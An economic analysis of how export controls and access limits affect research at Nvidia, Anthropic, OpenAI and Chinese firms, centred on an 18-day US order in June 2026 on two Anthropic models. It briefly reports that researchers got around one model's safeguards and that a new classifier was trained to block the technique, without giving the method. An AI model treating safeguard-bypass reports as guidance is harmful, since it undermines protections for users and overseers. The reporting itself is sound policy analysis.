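Nvidia's revenue from China fell by 19 percent in fiscal 2023, when the first controls took effect, and its total revenue hardly changed, yet it increased research spending by 39 percent. It had presumably planned much of that increase before the controls. During the boom that followed, its Chinese revenue tripled from its fiscal 2023 level, partly because it sold modified chips that the rules still allowed. But China's share of its total revenue fell from 26 percent in fiscal 2022 to 13 percent in fiscal 2025.

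The last column is hard to reconcile with a fixed research share. If Nvidia had kept spending 27 percent of its revenue on research, its research budget for fiscal 2025 would have been about $35 billion, not $12.9 billion. Between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, revenue grew by $103.5 billion and research spending by $5.6 billion, or about 5 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. This is close to Finkelstein's 6 cents for vaccines, but Nvidia's figure comes from a boom and may not hold for a company whose revenue is falling. The figure also reflects both how quickly a company can hire engineers and how much it wants to spend.

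The 2025 licence requirement for the H20 is a sharper test. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales in the quarter that ended in July 2025, but it still spent $4.3 billion on research that quarter, 39 percent more than a year earlier. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research, 43 percent more than the year before, and its revenue reached $215.9 billion.

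A company this profitable does not have to cut research when it loses one market, so the cash channel can't have had much effect. The incentive channel was probably weak too, because buyers outside China wanted more of Nvidia's advanced chips than it could supply. Nvidia could use the manufacturing capacity freed by lost Chinese sales to make chips for those buyers. Few of the suppliers in the New York Fed study had that option. Nvidia might still have spent more on research with full access to China, but its accounts can't show whether it would have.

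### Chips designed to stay under the limits

The controls did affect what Nvidia designed. Nvidia had only slowed the connections between chips for the A800 and H800, but it had to reduce the computing power of the H20 chip itself to meet the 2023 rule.

The H20's reported specifications show how closely Nvidia followed the rule. The chip performs up to 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance of

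148 × 16 = 2,368.

One of the limits in the 2023 rule began at a score of 2,400. Chips with a score between 1,600 and 2,400 also needed a licence if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was 3.2 or more. The H20 scored just under 2,400 and measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, just below the second limit.

The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, but it has more memory, and that memory is faster. Training a large model depends heavily on processing performance, while running a finished model often depends more on memory speed. The export rule measured processing performance but not memory speed. By reducing the first and increasing the second, Nvidia made a chip that was much weaker for training but still attractive for running models for users.

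The threshold clearly changed what Nvidia developed. The change was probably small relative to its whole research programme, though Nvidia does not publish what the export versions cost to design. All three chips were reduced versions of products it had already developed for other customers. Meanwhile, work on its strongest chips accelerated. Nvidia introduced its next generation, Blackwell, in 2024 and said that year that it would release new designs annually instead of every two years.

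Nvidia could therefore sell a weaker version abroad while improving the full version for customers at home, as Netscape had done with encryption. Demand outside China was more than enough to pay for a better chip than China was allowed to buy, so Nvidia did not limit its best chip to that level. A company that depended mainly on Chinese customers would have had much more reason to design for the export threshold first.

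Designing for a threshold is also risky because the government can move it. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on H20 stock and orders equalled about a third of its research spending in the previous fiscal year. An AI developer that prepared a weaker model for export would risk less, because it would have no unsold stock and could offer the same version to customers at home.

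## How much do frontier AI developers depend on foreign customers?

Nvidia could lose most of its Chinese sales and still raise its research budget because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. Whether an AI developer could do the same depends on how much of its revenue comes from abroad and who else pays for its research. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, on 26 October. On 19 November it became the first leading model developer to list on Wall Street, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI had not listed by then, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from its own statements and from leaks.

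### Shares of users and shares of revenue

Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), citing a confidential draft of the prospectus, reported that Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and that nearly two-thirds of it came from customers in the United States. Foreign customers therefore supplied slightly more than a third, or about $1.6 billion. Yet Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer usage of Claude came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025).

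| Developer | What the share measures | Share outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Consumer usage, September 2025 | Nearly 80% |
| Anthropic | Revenue, 2025 | Slightly over a third |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users, October 2025 | At least 57% (inferred) |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | Revenue from all products, 2024 | 51% |

The OpenAI figure is a lower bound. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The United States has about 340 million people, so about 460 million users would have been abroad even if every American used ChatGPT. Alphabet's share comes from its annual report and is mostly advertising revenue, so it shows little about who pays for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. But Google also uses Gemini to answer search queries, so a broad enough ban on foreign access could affect its advertising revenue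 too.

Usage shares overstate how much a developer earns abroad because many consumers pay nothing, while businesses pay for every request their software sends. Only $789 million of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from subscriptions. Even if foreigners had paid for 80 percent of those subscriptions, their payments would have made up just 14 percent of total revenue. OpenAI relies more on consumers, so its foreign share of revenue may be closer to the foreign share of its users, though this is a guess.

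Foreign revenue shares can also understate how much a developer depends on users abroad. An American software company that builds Claude into its product and sells it in Germany probably counts as an American customer. If a restriction barred the German users from reaching the model, Anthropic would lose revenue that it records as American. The foreign share is therefore a reasonable estimate of the revenue a ban on foreign customers would remove, but it may be too low for a ban on foreign users.

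A limit on sales to China alone would cost American developers very little revenue, because they have already given up most of that market. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services there, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere with majority owners in China and certain other countries. An unnamed Anthropic executive put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. If that meant $200 million to $300 million a year, it was 4 to 6 percent of Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), which had just passed $5 billion.

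According to Zhou's summary of the prospectus in *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic told investors that new US orders or laws could stop it from serving customers linked to China and require technical controls on access, which would narrow its addressable market. China might respond by restricting the use of American models. Anthropic also warned that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a restriction is.

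### Who pays for frontier work?

Until recently, investors paid most of Anthropic's costs. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) calculated that the company's computing and infrastructure costs were twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of revenue a year later. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and operating expenses of $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), though interim figures like these are normally unaudited. Customers thus covered 96 percent of its operating expenses, including research. A developer in this position has more to lose from limits on its market than one funded mainly by investors.

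Anthropic also has large reserves. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected about $79.4 billion more from the share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together, its holdings and the expected proceeds come to about $211 billion, not counting what it has spent or earned since September.

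Amazon and Google have each invested in Anthropic, rent it computing power, and sell its models to their own cloud customers. These sales brought in 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and Reuters estimates that the two companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar. If Anthropic lost its foreign customers, Amazon and Google would lose fees and their stakes in Anthropic would lose value, so they would have some reason to support the company. But they could also sell their own models to the same customers, unless the restriction covered those models too.

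Governments contribute little by comparison. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is little more than Anthropic earned in one day in the third quarter of 2026. Government orders kept American satellite makers in business when foreign customers left, but contracts this small could not do the same for an AI developer.

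Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and could keep funding Google's AI researchers for years without any foreign revenue from Gemini. OpenAI has no such parent. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI's revenue run rate would exceed $20 billion by the end of the year and that it had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Two months earlier The Information, citing an unnamed source, had reported that OpenAI expected to use up $115 billion in cash through 2029. The OpenAI figures are unaudited and about a year old, but they suggest that OpenAI needed investors far more than Anthropic does now.

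### What Anthropic has promised to spend

AI developers reserve computing power years before they know how much they can sell. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. According to CNN Chile, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. The payments due before the end of 2030 average $105 billion a year, far more than Anthropic has ever earned in a year, so its plans depend on customers it does not yet have.

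Anthropic can leave some of its contracts for computing power. From 2027, it can cancel a deal to rent capacity from SpaceX with 90 days' notice (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). Under other contracts, it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. But most of its customers pay according to use, and many can leave at any time. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic acknowledged slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements.

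Anthropic must pay for chips under fixed contracts even if they sit idle, which gives it another reason to use them for research when it loses customers. Where it rents computing power for short periods, it can cut costs by giving that capacity up. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on short-term rentals, at a much higher price than it pays under its long contracts. A 35 percent loss of revenue would have cost it about $5.9 billion that quarter. If it needed the short-term capacity only because customers were using the rest of its capacity, ending those rentals would have offset most of the loss.

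### Removing the foreign third

The research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July 2026 to $80 billion at the end of October. Anthropic has not confirmed the estimate, though it is consistent with reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. Over three months, the increase works out at

(80 ÷ 65)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 7.2 percent a month.

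Now remove 35 percent of revenue, which is roughly the foreign share in 2025. The run rate falls by $28 billion, to $52 billion. If the remaining business keeps growing by 7.2 percent a month, it takes

ln(80 ÷ 52) ÷ ln(1.072) ≈ 6.2 months

to return to $80 billion. At half that growth rate it takes about a year. The table also adds up the revenue for the following twelve months, to compare it with the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes under its computing contracts over roughly the same period.

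| Monthly growth | Time to regain $80 billion | Next year's revenue, all customers | Next year's revenue, US customers only | US revenue compared with computing payments due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | 6.2 months | $125 billion | $81 billion | 116% |
| 3.6% | 12.2 months | $100 billion | $65 billion | 93% |

Revenue from American customers alone would therefore cover the computing bill if growth held up, but would fall about $5 billion short if growth halved. Anthropic's other operating expenses ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter, excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation programme. With these included, the shortfall would be about $12 billion at the higher growth rate and $28 billion at the lower one. Even the larger shortfall is only 13 percent of the $211 billion that Anthropic had available, so the cash channel would give it little reason to cut research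 in the first year.

The growth rate matters more than the exact foreign share. Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent from the first quarter to the second, but only 47 percent from the second to the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also describes this slowdown. Growth of 47 percent a quarter is still 13.6 percent a month, fast enough to replace the third of revenue that comes from foreign customers in about 3.4 months. Later run-rate estimates imply slower growth, but the blogger thezvi expects growth to pick up again because of a new model (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

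The example probably understates the harm to Anthropic by assuming that its American business grows as fast as the whole company, since foreign sales may have been growing faster and may now exceed a third of the total. It probably overstates the harm by assuming that Anthropic would save nothing on computing by serving fewer people. Even after regaining $80 billion, Anthropic would earn 35 percent less than without the restriction. Because its computing payments are due to rise well above $70 billion a year, a permanent restriction would become harder to bear over time, especially if American growth slowed.

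### Investors react before customers leave

A market limit can reduce a company's value on the day investors hear of it. In the simplest valuation formula, a company is worth

V = C/(r − g),

where C is next year's cash profit, r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the rate at which they expect profits to grow. If r is 10 percent and g is 6 percent, the company is worth 25 times its profit. Suppose a new restriction takes away a third of expected profits, and investors also ask for 11 percent instead of 10 because the government might go further. The value falls to 13.3 times the original profit, a drop of 47 percent, before a single customer has left. The extra percentage point alone accounts for a drop of 20 percent.

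A company whose valuation falls has to sell more of itself to raise the same amount. In November 2026 investors paid $81.3 billion for about 5.4 percent of Anthropic, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. After a 47 percent drop, raising the same sum would have meant selling about 10 percent. Anthropic's owners would have disliked that, but they could still have paid for the next model. Such a drop would be far more serious for a developer that needs a new round of funding every year, because investors may wait until the government's intentions are clear.

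Falling valuations can also affect research by making researchers more expensive to retain. AI companies pay them partly in shares, so when the shares lose value, a company has to offer more shares or more cash to keep them from leaving.

Lenders also respond when a company loses foreign customers, as they did when American suppliers lost Chinese customers to blacklisting. Thezvi reports that Anthropic is rated BB+, one step below investment grade, so even modest bad news could make borrowing more expensive. But its total debt at the end of September was only $6.2 billion, in notes that Amazon can convert into shares. Higher borrowing costs would mainly affect the data centres it plans to finance later.

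The only actual test, the temporary ban of June 2026, gave little sign of lasting damage to Anthropic's value. The ban contributed to slower revenue growth that month, according to a Financial Times report relayed by PYMNTS's *Anthropic Touts 14-Fold Jump in Revenue for Would-Be Investors*, but investors said business later recovered. They expected Anthropic to seek a valuation of at least $2 trillion, compared with $965 billion in May. The company eventually sold its shares at a valuation below $2 trillion but still well above May's. These investors already owned part of Anthropic and stood to gain from a high price, and the company's rapid growth could have hidden a moderate loss from the ban.

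Shareholders also have limited power over how Anthropic spends its money. Its seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so they could maintain research spending if the share price fell, or slow development for reasons unrelated to the market. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. If that delay had followed an export ban, outsiders might easily have blamed the loss of customers.

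### The value of a model nobody else can use

A developer without foreign customers would still have a reason to continue frontier capability work, because it can use the model itself to write software, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train the next one. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this will see a stronger internal model as necessary for its survival, and would give it up only under much more pressure than the loss of a third of its sales.

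Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Nobody outside the company has verified the figure, and it measures who writes the code, not how much faster research goes. Suppose that coding takes up 40 percent of the time in a research project and that AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

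1/(0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.56,

because people still spend as long as before choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. Even if coding took no time at all, the factor would be only 1.67.

For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in the models would have to lead to another at least as large. If a new model speeds up research by 30 percentage points and each later model adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 60 points. That would still be valuable to the developer, and quite possibly enough to justify an expensive training run. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that AI cannot yet improve itself in this self-sustaining way. Anthropic also warned investors that models could pass hard-to-detect flaws on to their successors, so it might have to spend part of any time saved on checking new models.

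Anthropic's growth suggests that it still needs more staff and computing power. Its workforce grew by about 170 percent in the year to September 2026, to roughly 5,300 people, and its computing and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 rose by 329 percent. Much of that growth went into serving customers, so it doesn't rule out a large gain in research speed. Using its own models can preserve a developer's incentive to build better ones after foreign sales end, but it doesn't directly cover these costs. The money still has to come from domestic customers, investors or a parent company.

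## What did American AI developers do when foreign access was cut off in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans, and put them back on sale as soon as the government allowed it. There is little sign that its research slowed, but the ban was short and both sides hoped to end it quickly, so it is weak evidence of how a lasting ban would affect research. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it could lose its foreign customers and still pay for its research for at least a year.

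### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, particularly cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending software against attack.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg's account in Business Standard. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. As with other deemed exports, the requirement covered foreign employees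 in Anthropic's American offices. Anthropic had taken both models offline by ten that evening, Fortune (2026) reported.

The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic shut everyone out because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations described the order as "tantamount to a blanket ban" in practice. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale everywhere, so the company lost sales of two models, including in America, but kept the rest of its foreign market.

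A second letter, on 26 June, removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirements again. Fable 5 stayed under the original order until 30 June, when the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

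### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. BIS can require a licence when it sees such a risk, but lawyers at Mayer Brown point out in Mondaq that BIS's regulations tie this power to particular countries, while the letter covered the whole world. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down, arguing that it exceeded the government's legal authority.

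The immediate cause of the controls was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", in a Politico report quoted by IAPP. Officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

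Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other companies' publicly available models could do the same things. After further tests, it said that several of its own weaker models could too. It also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that are impossible to get around, so a single minor failure should not justify recalling a product. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

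Officials had to judge within hours how serious the problem was. Fable 5 is built on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5's safeguards keep those abilities from its users. A cautious decision was therefore understandable. Anthropic's own tests support its side of the argument, but it had a commercial interest in the result. The dispute was about whether Fable 5 was safe to sell, and no official in these accounts asked Anthropic to stop developing stronger models.

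### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) the government had asked for this. Around 20 organisations received access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Sam Altman told his staff that the administration would approve customers one by one, according to a report by The Information cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

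OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making it the normal procedure, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and foreign partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

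A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had not needed permission, citing a 2 June executive order that rules out mandatory federal licensing of AI models. Testing under that order is voluntary, so OpenAI could presumably have refused. But the Commerce Department had imposed a licence requirement on its closest rival two weeks earlier, which must have made the request harder to turn down.

The GPT-5.6 preview excluded nearly all American customers as well, so it was not a limit on foreign sales either. It did affect Anthropic, though. With Fable 5 off the market, customers could move to OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 but not to its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some reviewers later judged Sol comparable to Fable 5, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). A company banned while its rivals sold freely would probably lose more customers than Anthropic did in June.

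### Did anything slow down?

Fable 5 reached the public 30 days before GPT-5.6, but customers could use it for fewer than half of those days. The loss from a delay depends on how soon a rival catches up. An 18-day interruption takes up a tenth of a six-month lead but 60 percent of a 30-day one. If leads in AI are short, even a brief interruption can take away much of what a developer earns from being first.

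The ban's effect on revenue is harder to determine. Anthropic's investors said that the ban had contributed to slower growth in June. But all 18 days of the ban fell in the second quarter, when the company's revenue grew about three times as fast as in the third, which had no ban. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service analysis by Harris and Cho, puts the company's run rate at $14 billion in mid-February and more than $47 billion in May. If the May figure is from mid-month, the run rate grew by about $11 billion a month over that period. Sacra's later estimates imply growth of about $7 billion a month from mid-May to the end of July and $5 billion a month from then to October. Growth was thus lower in the period that included the ban, but it fell further after the ban ended, so something else must explain much of the slowdown.

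An upper limit on the direct loss is easier to calculate. At a run rate of $47 billion, Anthropic earns

$47 billion × 18/365 ≈ $2.3 billion

in 18 days from all its models together. It lost only part of this, since the older models stayed on sale and Fable 5 had been available for just three days. Even the full amount would have been small beside the company's cash reserves.

Nothing public indicates that research slowed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned cutting research or postponing a training run in its statements about the restrictions. On 30 June Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier, so it evidently still planned to build them. However, it had filed confidentially for a share offering four weeks earlier, which gave it good reason to sound confident.

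A moderate slowdown would also be nearly invisible from outside. If Anthropic had cut its research spending by 10 percent for the whole ban, that spending would have been 2 percent lower for the quarter, in a year when the company's computing and infrastructure costs more than quadrupled. If it had stopped hiring for 18 days and not caught up by September, it would have had roughly 250 fewer employees out of 5,300, based on the rate its workforce was growing.

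The effect of an 18-day ban would also be too small to see in capability indexes such as the one compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmark results into a single score. If all of Anthropic's frontier capability work had stopped during the ban, its models a year later would be behind by about 5 percent of a normal year's progress. New models arrive weeks or months apart, so even that gap would be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between releases. The highest score on such an index can also come from another developer, in which case it would not reflect a delay at Anthropic at all.

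American developers kept releasing new models after the June order. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, and Elon Musk announced that Grok 4.5 would follow shortly. But these later release dates are also weak evidence, because the developers must have done most of the work on those models before the order. Models that began training after it would be more informative, but some developers, including Anthropic, paused or delayed training between July and September for safety and security reasons.

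### More work on safeguards

The cutoff most clearly affected what Anthropic researched. Within the 18 days, the company trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so Fable 5 was slightly less useful to paying customers when it returned.

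Anthropic also promised to set up teams to work on security questions chosen jointly with the government, to set aside computing power for government testing and research, and to monitor reports of new weaknesses around the clock. It didn't say how many people or chips this would take, or whether they would come from frontier capability work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had already moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards.

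A developer in this position has good reason to spend more on safeguards. If an order would cost it $1 billion, and $100 million of extra safety work would cut the chance of an order from 30 to 10 percent, the work would save $200 million on average, twice what it costs. The company could also reduce the risk by building a weaker model, but then it would have less to sell even if no order came. An order that a developer can end by fixing a fault gives it a different incentive from a permanent rule against selling any model above a capability threshold.

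Before June, a developer might have assumed that an export order would cost it foreign sales only. After June it had to reckon with losing all its customers for a new model. In the earlier example, the next step in capability cost $9 billion and was worth $6 billion at home, $4 billion abroad and $2 billion for the developer's own use. If a letter removes only the foreign sales, the step is worth taking as long as the chance of a letter is below 75 percent. If the letter forces the developer to withdraw the model from everyone, with probability p, the expected gain in billions is

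12 − 10p − 9 = 3 − 10p,

and the developer should stop once p passes 30 percent. The calculation assumes that the letter is permanent, so it overstates the effect of an order like the one in June. It does suggest that checking customers' nationality could be worth a great deal to an AI developer, since it would keep the home market open when the foreign one closed.

### Why the episode reveals little about a lasting limit

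In June, neither side expected the ban to last. Sacks said the administration hoped Fable 5 would return as soon as possible, and Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding that it was working to resolve. Anthropic therefore had little reason to cancel a model due months later. A permanent ban would change a developer's incentives, and the events of June don't show how it would respond.

Anthropic was also in an unusually strong position, with large reserves and fast-growing sales at home. Harris and Cho note that it might struggle to keep developing its models if it lost a significant share of its revenue or of its investors' money, but the June ban was far too small to have that effect. A developer with less cash might have had to make cuts sooner.

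There is also no good company to compare it with. OpenAI, the obvious choice, had its new models held back by the government during the last days of the ban and for more than a week afterwards. If both companies had slowed by the same amount, comparing them would show no effect.

### Foreign researchers and foreign customers

The order could have slowed research even if Anthropic had lost no sales, because it barred foreign researchers from a model their own company had built. This would affect research immediately, while lost sales affect it only after the company changes its budget or plans. The government also dealt with staff access and sales separately. Anthropic's foreign staff regained access to Mythos 5 after 14 days, five days before the public regained access to Fable 5. Since both share one underlying model, the exemption for Mythos 5 probably removed most of the obstacle to research.

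The damage depends on how much work the foreign researchers could do without the new model. Suppose they make up 40 percent of a company's researchers, and the new model makes each researcher 10 percent more productive than the old one did. Going back to the old model would cut the foreign researchers' output by about 9 percent and the company's total research output by 3.6 percent. Over 14 days, the company would lose the equivalent of half a day of research by the whole team. If the foreign researchers could do no useful work without the new model, the company would lose 40 percent of its output and fall behind by 5.6 days. The actual loss in June was probably closer to half a day, because the order named only two models and the staff could carry on with older ones.

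The second figure becomes more realistic if the ban lasts. The company would build its next model with the help of the restricted one, or on top of it, and each new model might fall under the same rule. It could apply for licences for individual employees, assign foreign staff to other work or replace them. Some foreign staff might leave for employers abroad. A ban on staff access could therefore slow frontier capability work more than the loss of foreign customers would, even at a company with plenty of money.

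A government can restrict customers' access without restricting employees' access. A licence rule for customers that exempted the developer's employees, as the second letter did for Mythos 5, would affect the developer only through lost sales. Evidence that a broader order had slowed research would therefore be a poor guide to such a rule's effects.

### What Anthropic warned would stop

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic warned that the government's standard, if applied to the whole industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The warning is about releasing models to users, not about stopping research. A developer that cannot release a model can still train it, test it and use it internally.

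Anthropic warned that if a government recalled models for minor weaknesses, it would end up recalling them all, because someone will eventually find such a weakness in every model. Later events suggest that the government did not apply so strict a standard. OpenAI wrote that no single safeguard is enough against a determined attacker, but GPT-5.6 still went on public sale in July. Fable 5 also came back, although Anthropic still expected people to find more weaknesses in it.

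If deployments stopped for a year or more, research would probably suffer too, because developers would have only their older models to sell. Those that rely on new investment would be affected first. However, this is a further argument about money, which Anthropic did not make in its statement.

### Limits that Anthropic chose itself

Anthropic had twice limited its own market before the June order.

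| Limit | Who decided | Who lost access | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese-owned companies, September 2025 | Anthropic | Companies with majority owners in China and certain other countries | No end date |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Everyone except about 50 partners | About two months, until Fable 5 |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | In practice, everyone | 18 days, less for some users of Mythos 5 |
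| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Everyone except about 20 organisations | 13 days |

The 2025 ban on Chinese-owned companies was closer to an export control than the June order was in practice, because only the ban took away customers by nationality and left the rest of the market open. By an Anthropic executive's estimate, it cost the company 4 to 6 percent of its revenue run rate at the time. The run rate then grew from about $5 billion to $14 billion by February 2026, or about 23 percent a month. At that pace Anthropic made up the loss in six to nine days, and within a year of the ban it had released Mythos Preview and Fable 5. But a company that chooses its own limits will tend to choose ones it can afford. A government might impose much larger ones, and at a time when growth is slower.

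Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, according to Harris and Cho, rather than because of who the customers were. About two months later, the company had a model of the same class ready for the public, with stronger safeguards. The restricted release evidently did not end work on such models. It may even have encouraged that work, because Anthropic could earn much more from a version that was safe enough to sell widely.

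A restriction can also bring a company new customers. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of its models. The company's Defense Department contract was worth up to $200 million. Even if the department had paid all of that in one year, it would have equaled only 1.4 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue that month. Some defence contractors also stopped using Claude, but the day after the order it became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Harris and Cho conclude that the government's actions might not have much financial effect on Anthropic, though the company told the courts that those actions were doing it irreparable harm.

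### No new order on models since October

The US government has not announced another export order on an AI model since October 2026. The November rule on remote access to chips mainly limits Chinese developers' access to computing power. Holland & Knight noted that the rule also removed the unenforced control on model weights.

At the beginning of December, American developers could therefore sell their models in most of the world, but they could not be sure this would last. A new order might come as an unpublished letter, and the public might learn of it only when a developer withdraws a product.

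## Do restrictions slow Chinese developers or push them to do more?

American rules limit the chips that Chinese AI developers can buy, and a rule that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would limit how they may supply their strongest models to foreigners. These restrictions may well have opposite effects. A company that loses a supplier may do more research to work around the loss, while a company that loses customers has less reason to do research. Studies of Chinese companies in other industries mostly fit this pattern, but they are an imperfect guide to AI because AI developers need chips for the research itself.

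### Chinese companies that lost American supplies

The best evidence that scarcity can increase research comes from a June 2007 BIS rule that required licences for certain dual-use goods going to military users in China. BIS had proposed to control 77 categories of physical goods but dropped 18 after a review. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods before 2007 with companies that had imported only the goods BIS dropped. The value of the affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent. Other countries replaced only part of the loss, and the companies' total imports of these goods fell by 55.4 percent.

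The affected companies raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent relative to the comparison companies. Their patents related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 percent, but their patents on other subjects also rose by 41.6 percent, so they did more than copy what they could no longer import. Their Chinese suppliers' patents on the controlled goods more than quadrupled, apparently from a low base, while the suppliers' other patents did not change significantly. These suppliers had lost an American competitor, so the ordinary market-size effect could explain much of their response.

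BIS kept its controls on the goods with the most military value, and companies that import such goods may work in industries that the Chinese government was favouring anyway. Liu and colleagues adjust for each company's earlier growth and conditions in its county, but a national subsidy for strategic industries could still explain part of the increase. A patent count is also a poor measure of quality. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, mentions another study, of dual-use controls from 2007 to 2019, in which Chinese technology manufacturers produced "more high-quality innovations". If that result holds, the extra patents reflected some real innovation.

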